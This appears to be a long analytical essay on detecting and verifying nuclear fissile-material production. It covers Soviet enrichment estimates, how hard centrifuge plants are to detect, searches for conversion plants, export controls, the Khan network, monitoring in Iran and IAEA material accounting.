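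In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to the Verkh Neyvinsk plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Lowenhaupt writes that this was about half of what Oak Ridge consumed. A later CIA study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, put the capacity available in the whole region at about 6,500 megawatts, so the plant was taking roughly 15% of it. Three months after Reeves finished, a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

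The U-2 photographs confirmed the plant's power supply but not how much enriched uranium it made. At the modern rate of 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, 900 megawatts running all year would produce enough for nearly 700 bombs. An early plant probably needed more electricity per SWU and would have produced less. To estimate output from the power supply, analysts had to know how efficient Soviet equipment was, and they could not assume it resembled their own. Lowenhaupt recalled in another article, the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, that the Soviet engineers had designed their own facilities and that interpreting photographs of them took months.

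Reeves was also measuring a plant that the CIA already knew about. He found that an unidentified atomic complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was using up to 100 megawatts, but he could not determine from that figure what the complex did. The U-2 flight revealed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

### What the centrifuge changed

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules become slightly more concentrated near the wall. The International Panel on Fissile Materials dates the centrifuge's commercial success to the 1970s. It reported in 2007 that every country that had built a new enrichment plant in the previous three decades had chosen centrifuges. The last American and French gaseous diffusion plants have since closed.

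With modern centrifuges, the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk would have needed about 19 megawatts to do the same work, well within Reeves's 150-megawatt margin of error. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year uses 27 kilowatts, about a nine-hundredth of the heat from a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The building can also be small. In a study published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004), an American research group, nuclear specialists judged small secret enrichment plants far easier to build and run than experts had thought 25 years earlier. A key reason they gave was the spread of centrifuge technology, which needs much less energy and space than older methods.

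Centrifuge plants also leak very little. Most of their pipes hold gas below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in before uranium can leak out. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the radioactivity in the exhaust air from Urenco's large commercial centrifuge plant at Gronau, Germany, corresponds to 2 grams of natural uranium a year, about as much as a tonne of ordinary rock contains. Urenco attributes most of this to uranium already in the local air, which the plant's ventilation draws in and expels. The uranium concentration at the site fence is no higher than elsewhere in the region.

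Some uranium still escapes, and inspectors inside a plant can find it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress, states that no industrial process can contain every trace. Laboratories can analyse single particles a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a particle of highly enriched uranium is a clear warning in a plant that should only make reactor fuel. Far from the plant, these traces are of little use because the wind dilutes them until the natural uranium in dust masks them.

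In 2007 the International Panel on Fissile Materials rated how well remote methods could detect each stage of production (see the table below). "Near the site" means sampling outside the fence of a known facility, and "wide-area" means searching a region for an unknown one.

| Stage | Ordinary satellite images | Thermal satellite images | Sampling near the site | Wide-area sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
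| Reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocessing | No | No | Yes | Large plants only |
| Conversion to uranium hexafluoride | No | No | Yes | Large plants only (modelled) |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaseous diffusion | Yes | Yes | Likely (modelled) | No |
| Centrifuge enrichment | No | No | Unlikely | No |

Electromagnetic enrichment, an older method that the United States used during World War II, separates uranium isotopes by bending beams of charged atoms in a magnetic field.

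The centrifuge row is the only one without a "yes" or "likely". The panel concluded that centrifuge plants were "virtually undetectable" by satellite and wide-area sampling. A year later, Kemp wrote that no publicly known method could detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

### Searching for conversion plants

Kemp, who had also worked on the krypton-85 estimates for Tokai, proposed looking for secret conversion plants instead. Centrifuges are useless without uranium hexafluoride, the gas these plants make. If inspectors verified the stocks and output of every declared conversion plant, and knew about all imports, a state with hidden centrifuges would have to buy the gas on the black market or make it in secret. Finding a secret conversion plant would therefore be strong evidence of secret enrichment.

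Conversion plants leak more because their pipes hold the gas above atmospheric pressure. What escapes, however, is uranium with its natural mix of isotopes, the same mix as in ordinary dust. Measuring uranium in the air would therefore reveal very little, so Kemp suggested looking for a particular compound. When uranium hexafluoride meets moisture in the air, it reacts:

UF6 + 2H2O → UO2F2 + 4HF.

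The hydrogen fluoride (HF) soon reacts with whatever it touches. The other product, uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), is a stable solid that can drift for days as very fine dust. Natural uranium in the air is usually an oxide, and *Ultrafast Laser Filament-induced Fluorescence Spectroscopy of Uranyl Fluoride* (Skrodzki, Burger and colleagues) describes the natural background of uranyl fluoride in the atmosphere as negligible. Inspectors do find the compound at plants, and *Characterization of Uranium Oxyfluoride Particles for Nuclear Safeguards* (Kips, Crowhurst and colleagues) traces the fluorine-bearing particles in their swipe samples to small releases of uranium hexafluoride.

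To estimate how far away the dust might be detected, Kemp imagined a plant that converted 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year, enough feed for one bomb if the state was short of centrifuges. He assumed it leaked at the same rate as an American plant from the 1960s, about 0.24 grams of uranium per kilogram converted. On these assumptions, the plant would release 3.8 kg of uranium hexafluoride a year, about 10 grams a day. He then used a weather model to simulate 16 days of releases from an airport in central Texas in January 2003.

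At 200 to 300 km from the source, uranyl fluoride made up about one part per billion of the dust in typical city air. Detecting it beyond 400 km would require a sensitivity of 0.1 parts per billion. Many laboratory methods are that sensitive to other substances, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in such dilute and mixed samples. The compound would make up a larger share of the dust in clean rural air, which contains about a twenty-fifth as much dust as city air, and a smaller share in desert air, which can contain more than ten times as much dust as city air.

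The detection range of 200 to 300 km is probably optimistic. Kemp chose a plume that spread further than about 70% of those he simulated, and he assumed that no other conversion plant in the region was releasing the same compound. The assumed leak rate matters even more. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that a modern conversion plant would lose only about 20 grams of the 6 tonnes of uranium needed for a bomb. Kemp's hypothetical plant loses about 2.6 kg, 130 times as much, mostly because it leaks more per kilogram and partly because it handles more uranium. Because the concentration downwind is proportional to the release, the panel's estimate implies that the share of uranyl fluoride at 200 to 300 km would be below 0.01 parts per billion, less than a tenth of the lowest detection limit Kemp considered.

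Kemp defended the old leak rate, arguing that someone building a plant in secret might work to 1960s standards. This is plausible for a first attempt, but a treaty could hardly depend on that assumption.

Accidents would be much easier to detect, but Kemp concluded that verification could not rely on them. In his simulation, a 200 kg spill gave concentrations thousands of times higher, at distances of 400 to 800 km. He knew of only one case from which to estimate how often large spills happen, at the Sequoyah Fuels plant in Oklahoma, where one cylinder out of about 11,600 released its entire contents. A plant supplying one bomb a year would fill about one such cylinder annually, so at that rate it would have one large accident in 10,000 years. An inexperienced crew would surely do worse, and most American plants had some kind of cylinder accident, so the true rate is unknown.

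### What newer work has changed

Eight years later, in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp (2016) was sceptical about environmental sensing as a whole. He observed that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system, which he attributed to high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about signal strength. He wrote that more research could improve the prospects, but that long-term verification of nuclear agreements would have to rely on other methods because states can take countermeasures.

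His own earlier proposal is the best reply to that conclusion, since conversion plants leak more than centrifuges and a state cannot enrich uranium without the gas they produce. But the difference between the 1960s plant and a modern one supports the sceptical view, because ordinary good practice by operators with nothing to hide already removes most of what a distant sensor would detect.

In 2018 Kemp told MIT News' *Explained* that he still wanted to develop sensors for uranyl fluoride cheap enough to place all around a country. He pictured sealed, solar-powered boxes, each with a small fan to blow air over a detector. After an alarm, analysts would use weather data to trace the dust back to a few buildings or city blocks, and inspectors could then ask to look inside. The sensor did not exist yet, and he called the sensitivity it would need "exceedingly high". Skrodzki and colleagues have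 tried to solve part of the problem by making the compound glow under a laser.

This plan is compatible with his 2016 conclusion, because such sensors would only have to show inspectors where to look. Kemp also told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear programme came from traditional intelligence rather than from IAEA inspections. Making fissile material takes many people and a lot of time, so an intelligence service has some chance of hearing about it, whatever the technology. He added that this intelligence can be unreliable, especially in closed societies such as North Korea.

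Satellites have improved far more than air sampling has. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, list commercial satellites that can show details about 30 cm across, and judge that sharper pictures would no longer matter much. The bigger change is how often satellites pass over. By 2021 groups of small satellites were photographing the whole planet every day, and Glaser and Niemeyer expected the interval to fall to a few hours soon. Radar satellites can image sites through most clouds, and software can flag changes at a site for an analyst to examine.

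These advances make it quicker to check a suspicious building, and daily images might catch unusual construction or traffic, but centrifuge plants still don't have a distinctive appearance. In *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) thought commercial imagery might help the IAEA, but said these plants' weak physical signatures limit remote sensing. Someone usually has to tell analysts which building to watch if the plant is inside an unremarkable one.

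Glaser and Niemeyer see promise in using drones for air sampling, since they could carry sensors along routes that a cheating state would find hard to predict. They also mention better models of how the wind carries a release and machine-learning programs that search noisy data for patterns. But they report that centrifuge plants remain the hardest facilities to detect, as a large study for the IAEA found in the 1990s and later work confirmed. As of 2021, the agency was still not using wide-area sampling. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that technologies then under development could significantly increase the chances of finding undeclared sites, but a quarter of a century later this had not happened for centrifuges.

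### From reactor fuel to weapon-grade uranium

Inspectors know where a declared civil enrichment plant is, but its product is much closer to weapon-grade uranium than the percentages suggest. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%. Enrichment is mostly the work of removing uranium-238, and the plant removes most of the uranium-238 early in the process. A state needs nearly 5,500 kg of natural uranium to make 25 kg of weapon-grade material, but only about 520 kg if it starts with uranium enriched to 5%.

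The separative work formula gives the effort remaining from each starting point. The last column is for a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 25 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | Work remaining | Time in a 5,000-SWU plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,460 kg | 0% | 4,820 SWU | about 50 weeks |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 520 kg | 78% | 1,080 SWU | about 11 weeks |
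| 20% enriched uranium | 116 kg | 92% | 390 SWU | about 4 weeks |

These figures assume an ideally efficient plant. They also assume that enriching natural uranium leaves tails with 0.3% uranium-235, and that the later steps leave tails at the natural 0.7%, which the operator can reuse as feed. Real plants would do somewhat worse, but the proportions would be similar.

Civil enrichment plants are also large by military standards. A big power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. Enriching that fuel to 4.5% takes about 125,000 SWU, enough to enrich natural uranium for 25 bombs. Commercial plants usually serve many reactors.

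In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser examined a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If its owner reconfigured one-eighth of it to make weapon material and fed that part with 5% enriched uranium from the rest, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month. It would need an initial stockpile of only ten days' normal production. In a 2017 article with the same title, Walker and Goldston simulated several kinds of misuse and found that timely detection was a challenge for international safeguards at large modern plants. In the Los Alamos paper *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues judged that the IAEA needed to strengthen its existing methods to detect highly enriched uranium production at such plants.

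A secret centrifuge plant would also be harder to find if it used low-enriched uranium from a declared plant. Starting from 5% enriched uranium, it could make one bomb's worth a year using an average of only about 6 kilowatts. It would not need a secret conversion plant, because the low-enriched uranium at an enrichment plant is already hexafluoride gas. Searching for conversion plants therefore protects against secret enrichment only if inspectors also keep count of the low-enriched uranium at declared plants.

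The International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed limiting the spread of nationally owned centrifuge plants, and suggested that multinational bodies could own and run all enrichment plants. That would revive part of the 1946 plan and apply it to centrifuges, a technology the plan's drafters did not expect. Goldston and colleagues proposed a narrower remedy that would not change who owns the plants. Instruments would run unattended inside each plant and detect a change in its use quickly enough for the IAEA to start following up while the change was still under way.

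## Why production passes through few plants and suppliers

A state with a hidden centrifuge plant still needs uranium to feed it, a second plant to turn that uranium into gas, and a source of centrifuges. A stage of production is a chokepoint if it is unavoidable and few plants or suppliers can perform it. Enrichment may not be one, even though four companies do over 99% of the world's enrichment at 13 sites. A plant that supplies one bomb a year needs less than a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity, and many states may be able to build one with parts they make at home.

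### Which stages are chokepoints

Control works best at a stage that a bomb-maker can't avoid, that is expensive to set up, that few organisations perform, and that uses equipment with few other purposes. No stage between the mine and the finished weapon component clearly meets all four conditions.

| Stage | Unavoidable? | Costly? | Few operators? | Recognisable equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
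| Uranium mining | Yes, for both routes | Not for a few tonnes | No | No |
| Conversion to uranium hexafluoride | For diffusion and centrifuges | Not on a small scale | Yes, commercially | Partly |
| Enrichment | For a uranium bomb | Diffusion yes, basic centrifuges much less | Yes, commercially | Whole machines yes, many parts no |
| Reactor | For a plutonium bomb | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reprocessing | For a plutonium bomb | Less than a reactor | Yes | Partly |
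| Making weapon components | Yes | No | Yes, but secret | No |

Mining is the only stage before the weapon itself that both routes share, but uranium is too common to be a bottleneck. One bomb takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and the world's mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2007), claimed that his country had the world's sixth-largest reserves after prospectors had covered only 30% of its territory.

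Only a handful of commercial plants convert uranium to gas. The WISE Uranium Project, which keeps lists of nuclear fuel plants, puts their combined nominal capacity at about 62,000 tonnes of uranium a year, nearly a quarter of it at one plant in Metropolis, Illinois. That total is about 11,000 times what one bomb requires, so a secret plant could be tiny by commercial standards. A state can also skip this step by making plutonium in a reactor that runs on natural uranium.

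Reactors are expensive and conspicuous, but more than 400 of them produce power in about 30 countries. Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapon material. Reprocessing plants are much rarer. They need heavy shielding and remote handling, but much of the rest of a plant is ordinary chemical equipment, which is why the "quick and simple" plant described in the 1977 Oak Ridge memorandum worried people.

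### Who runs the plants

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states for 2025. Nineteen were operating, in 11 states. Argentina's plant shows no sign of production, Japan's has produced nothing since 2019, and the status of Iran's two plants is uncertain after Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 and early 2026. Adding up SIPRI's figures for the operating plants by company gives the following shares.

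| Operator | Operating plants | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom (Russia) | 4 | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco (Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, United States) | 4 | 17.5 | 27% |
| CNNC (China) | 4 | 10.7–11.7 | 17% |
| Orano (France) | 1 | 7.5 | 11% |
| Plants in Brazil, India, North Korea and Pakistan, and Centrus (United States) | 6 | about 0.1 | 0.2% |

The last row matters most for proliferation. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta has a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year, enough for six to nine bombs, and North Korea's at Yongbyon has 8,000 to 16,000, enough for two or three. Both plants are too small to matter as suppliers of reactor fuel.

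The enrichment market has few suppliers mainly for commercial reasons. A large plant can serve many reactors, and a country with a few reactors can buy enrichment abroad for less than the cost of building its own plant. This arrangement lasts only while buyers trust their suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment analysis found that interruptions in fuel supply to Brazil in 1974 and Iran in 1979 strengthened both countries' decisions to enrich at home. A supplier that uses its position to pressure a customer may therefore lead that customer to build its own enrichment plant.

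The big operators are also expanding. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Orano is adding 2.5 million SWU a year of capacity in France and plans a 7.4 million SWU-a-year plant at Oak Ridge. Several newcomers also have plans in the United States, including one that would use lasers to separate the isotopes. The analyst Hui Zhang has identified three new centrifuge plants in China that could start operating as early as late 2026. His estimates imply a total of about 15.5 to 17 million SWU a year at CNNC's three main sites.

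Zhang dated the construction of these plants from satellite photographs of their main buildings and cooling towers. He could do this, despite the finding that centrifuge plants are nearly invisible from space, because he was watching known sites and each new plant has some 300 times the capacity needed for one bomb a year.

Fewer states operate reprocessing plants. SIPRI lists 18 facilities, 12 of which were operating in 2025 in eight nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Britain, the ninth nuclear-armed state, shut its last big reprocessing plant in 2022. Japan began building a plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027.

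Orano's two plants at La Hague are designed to reprocess 2,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, about two-thirds of the design capacity of all operating reprocessing plants. Used fuel from light-water reactors is about 1% plutonium, so at full capacity La Hague could separate 20 tonnes a year, or 2,500 significant quantities. The other operating plants mostly belong to governments, and India has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to IAEA inspection. Reprocessing thus has few operators, but most are governments that already have nuclear weapons and are not obliged to admit inspectors.

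### Three kinds of fabrication

"Fabrication" can mean three activities, which differ greatly as places for control. One is fuel fabrication, in which plants press uranium powder into pellets, load the pellets into metal tubes and join the tubes into assemblies. Each assembly has a serial number, so inspectors can then count objects instead of weighing powder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Major U.S. Fuel Cycle Facility Sites* lists five active fuel fabrication plants. Most such plants worldwide handle only low-enriched or natural uranium, but two of the American ones, at Erwin and Lynchburg, also handle highly enriched uranium for naval reactors.

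Mixed-oxide plants make fuel from uranium and separated plutonium. They deserve much closer attention because a thief or a cheating state could use that plutonium in a weapon without a reactor or an enrichment plant. China has completed a demonstration plant in Gansu province designed to make 20 tonnes of this fuel a year, which Zhang expects could supply its new fast reactors. Fuel for fast reactors is typically about a fifth plutonium, so at full output the plant would handle about 4 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 500 significant quantities. Much of it would be loose powder, which inspectors have to measure rather than count.

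Weapon-component shops cast and machine the metal for a bomb. Every weapons programme needs one, but the work fits in a small building and uses furnaces and machine tools that other industries also use. It is also quick, as Cochran's estimate for the Hiroshima bomb shows. Governments keep the shape and mass of the components secret, so inspectors can't measure them freely.

That secrecy causes problems even when a state tries to give up material. The United States has declared 49.4 tonnes of plutonium surplus to its military needs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that most of it is still in weapon components. Only about 3 tonnes are under IAEA safeguards.

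### Export controls and what purchases reveal

Supplier states have tried to control the equipment as well as the plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply states without nuclear weapons with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to make it, unless safeguards apply to the material involved. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so a group of exporters began meeting in 1971 to agree on a list, which they published in 1974. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its first chairman, and the list became known as the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

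In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's first list resembles the Zangger list and covers reactors, heavy water, and plants and specialised equipment for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group added a second list for goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, known as dual-use goods, including precision machine tools, high-strength metals and fibres, vacuum equipment and certain electronics.

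Neither group is a treaty organisation, so each member enforces the lists through its own export laws. A determined buyer can look for a country that enforces them badly or a company that doesn't ask questions. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises governments for reacting to new buying methods instead of anticipating them, because their policies take too little account of how smuggling networks adapt.

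Export controls can help with detection even when they fail to stop a sale. A state that needs a specialised part has to ask a supplier for it, and customs or intelligence officials can learn of the order, a refused licence or an unusual shipping route. A King's College London collection of case studies describes how legal trade can also provide evidence under the Additional Protocol. Exporters' governments notify the IAEA of sales of nuclear equipment, and the agency can check whether the importing state has declared the purchase and question it if it hasn't.

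The comparison works only for reported sales, and the Protocol's export notices mostly concern equipment made for nuclear use. Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), in *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards from Studying Supply Chains*, identify oversight of manufacturing as a point where trade controls and safeguards overlap. They studied covert purchases of parts for the drones used against Ukraine. A government will struggle to control exports of a sensitive part if it doesn't know which of its companies can make it, and inspectors have the same problem when a state makes the part for itself.

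### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with copied centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan then bought parts and machinery from European firms, sometimes legally, because export control lists at the time did not name every component. By the early 1980s Pakistan could make HEU.

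Khan and his associates later sold what they had learned. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network had middlemen in several countries and didn't depend on Pakistan for everything it sold. For Libya, it ordered thousands of parts from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This showed that any competent workshop with the right drawings could supply parts, not just the few European suppliers that had seemed to be the chokepoint.

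The analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued at a Wilson Center event that the linked programmes in Iran, North Korea and Libya went unnoticed for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts considered centrifuges too complex for such states. If he is right, confidence in the chokepoint made people less likely to look for leaks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sokolski writes in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that the United States "sat on intelligence" about Khan, so some officials knew of the problem and held back.

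In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December and handed over its equipment. The United States shipped some of it to Oak Ridge, as a photograph on the Belfer Center's page for *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* shows. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

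The network's size, which had made it useful to its customers, now helped investigators. The suppliers named in Libya's records had also served other buyers, so the IAEA could compare what the sellers had offered with what each buyer admitted. In early 2004 Iran acknowledged that it had received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, which it had left out of the supposedly complete account it gave the agency the previous October. Libya's records had helped to reveal this omission, but by then the network had been trading for more than fifteen years.

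### Watching centrifuge manufacture in Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited enrichment and let inspectors monitor the supply chain behind the enrichment plants. The Additional Protocol requires a state to declare where it makes certain centrifuge parts. The 2015 agreement went further by requiring Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, which form the spinning cylinder of a centrifuge, and to declare the machines that made them. For 20 years, inspectors could count and number the parts and keep the production sites under continuous surveillance. Spare centrifuges went into monitored storage.

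For 25 years, the agency could also track uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore, as it moved from Iran's mills or importers to the declared conversion plant. Purchases of goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists needed approval through a separate procurement channel, so buying them outside that channel would be a violation whatever the purpose.

With centrifuge manufacturing and uranium ore being monitored, a secret enrichment plant in Iran would also have needed secret versions of a uranium source, a conversion plant and a centrifuge workshop. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors or intelligence services had a 30% chance of finding each of these four operations. If the chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). They would not be independent, since one careful organisation might run all four, but the extra sites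 and workers would still create more opportunities for a leak.

Iran Watch, a site that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reports that Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges just before the June 2025 attacks. Dividing SIPRI's estimates of Iran's enrichment capacity in February 2025 by this number gives roughly 3 to 4 separative work units (SWU) per machine a year. A secret plant starting from natural uranium would have needed well over a thousand of these average machines to supply one bomb a year, so a reliable count of rotors could have revealed the diversion of that many.

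The system had two weaknesses. First, the count began with Iran's inventory, so it could miss parts Iran had already made and hidden. Second, controlling ore helped only while Iran had little enriched uranium, because a secret plant fed with enriched gas would need neither ore nor a new conversion plant. The agreement's enrichment limits kept that stock small at first, but Iran exceeded them after the United States withdrew in 2018.

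Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to the manufacturing records in February 2021 and had the agency's cameras removed in June 2022. Restarting the cameras would not fill that gap, because inspectors don't know how many rotors workers made in the meantime. In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged from satellite images that Iran did not appear able to make centrifuges in significant numbers. That assessment covers the damaged workshops but not any machines that Iran may have moved or stored before the attacks.

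### Can states build centrifuges without imports?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer stop states from enriching uranium. He claims that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or controlled imports. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

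Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He argues that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because the tools a centrifuge programme needs, which were state of the art in the 1950s, became common. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces a passage from his article that shows the change in scale. The Oak Ridge diffusion plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. Kemp estimated that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year, for as little as $20 million.

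In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins reports Kemp's finding that 13 of the 20 states built their enrichment plants without outside help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees with Kemp. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on Kemp's article, instead says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, claim more cautiously that even moderately advanced nations can build and run the machines.

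The record of states that wanted the bomb gives Kemp less support. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the main cases of concern, lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and concludes that none could make centrifuges on its own and that all looked for foreign suppliers. According to the summary of a Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on the trade, states seeking weapons rarely build their programmes alone. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries, so their success is weak evidence about what Libya could do.

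Buying a part doesn't prove that the buyer couldn't have made it. A government in a hurry will import if it can, and tighter controls might have pushed Pakistan or Iran towards slower work at home instead of stopping them. The historical record doesn't show what these states would have done without suppliers. Kemp's evidence is enough to show that export controls won't always work, but the claim about "nearly all states" goes beyond the cases that have been tested under pressure.

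The stronger argument for export controls is that they delay programmes and make them more expensive, and Kemp accepts part of it. According to Jenkins, Kemp grants that controls force states to develop the technology themselves, spend time troubleshooting and settle for less capable machines. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Export controls account for only some of those 19 years, because Iran also had technical problems and suspended work under diplomatic pressure. Libya reportedly paid the Khan network around $100 million, five times Kemp's estimate of the cost of a plant, and never had a working plant.

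Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions that could not run a research programme. He adds that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Controls are therefore likely to delay badly organised states more than competent ones.

He would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as threats from neighbours and the status a bomb brings. That approach also has a mixed record. In an essay for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Richard Cleary reviewed American attempts in the 1970s to dissuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and found little reason for optimism. Jenkins is more hopeful, pointing out that only nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining.

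Kemp's argument is most troubling for verification because a state that makes centrifuge parts at home may leave no trade record, while one that buys them abroad leaves orders, payments and shipments for others to find. Without that record, inspectors would need the kind of access to domestic workshops that Iran granted for five years, and most states have never accepted continuous monitoring there.

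## How inspectors account for material at declared plants

Inspectors have much better access to declared nuclear plants than to centrifuge workshops. In states that have placed all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA checks each plant's accounts, measures the material independently, and uses seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. This works well at reactors, where inspectors can count large, numbered fuel assemblies. It works less well at plants that handle plutonium or uranium as liquid, powder or gas, because the measurement error at a big plant can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

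The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. It is the model for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons.

### The aim and the deadlines

INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Because of the phrase "purposes unknown", inspectors only have to show that material is missing, not that anyone is using it to build a bomb.

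The model agreement does not define "timely". The advisory group that proposed the significant quantities in 1977 also proposed detection times, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the other parts of the weapon. Cochran lists these estimates alongside the goals the IAEA uses to plan its inspections.

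| Diverted material | Estimated time to make components | IAEA timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in fresh fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply to an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once. For a gradual diversion, the deadline is one year after it starts, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The IAEA may also accept longer times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

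Deadlines for inspections are useful only if inspectors have access to the material. In July 2025, the month after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the one-month goal applied to its HEU and that a check was overdue. Nearly a year later, the agency still could not say how large the stockpile was or where Iran kept it, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The last known figure was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities.

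### One inspection cycle

The cycle begins before any nuclear material arrives, when the state sends the IAEA a description of the plant. This includes the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route material will take through it, and how the operator will measure that material. Inspectors can visit to check that the building matches the description.

The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains can be measured. It also chooses "strategic points" for measurements and equipment. Inspectors on routine visits may go only to those points and to the records. If one step of the process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it. Inspectors then account for what goes in and comes out without seeing how the step works.

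The operator records every batch that enters or leaves an area, measuring plutonium in grams. The state reports these changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, so a shipment on 1 March may not appear in a report until the end of April. That is too slow for a one-month deadline, so inspectors and instruments at the plant have to provide timely detection for separated plutonium and HEU.

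At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the plant. At a large plant this physical inventory takes about a week, according to Kuperman and colleagues, because workers have to clean out the equipment, measure what they find and resolve discrepancies. The operator then works out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

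Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. Its books then show 600 kg. If the operator measures only 560 kg, the MUF is 40 kg. The MUF is negative if the operator measures more than the books show.

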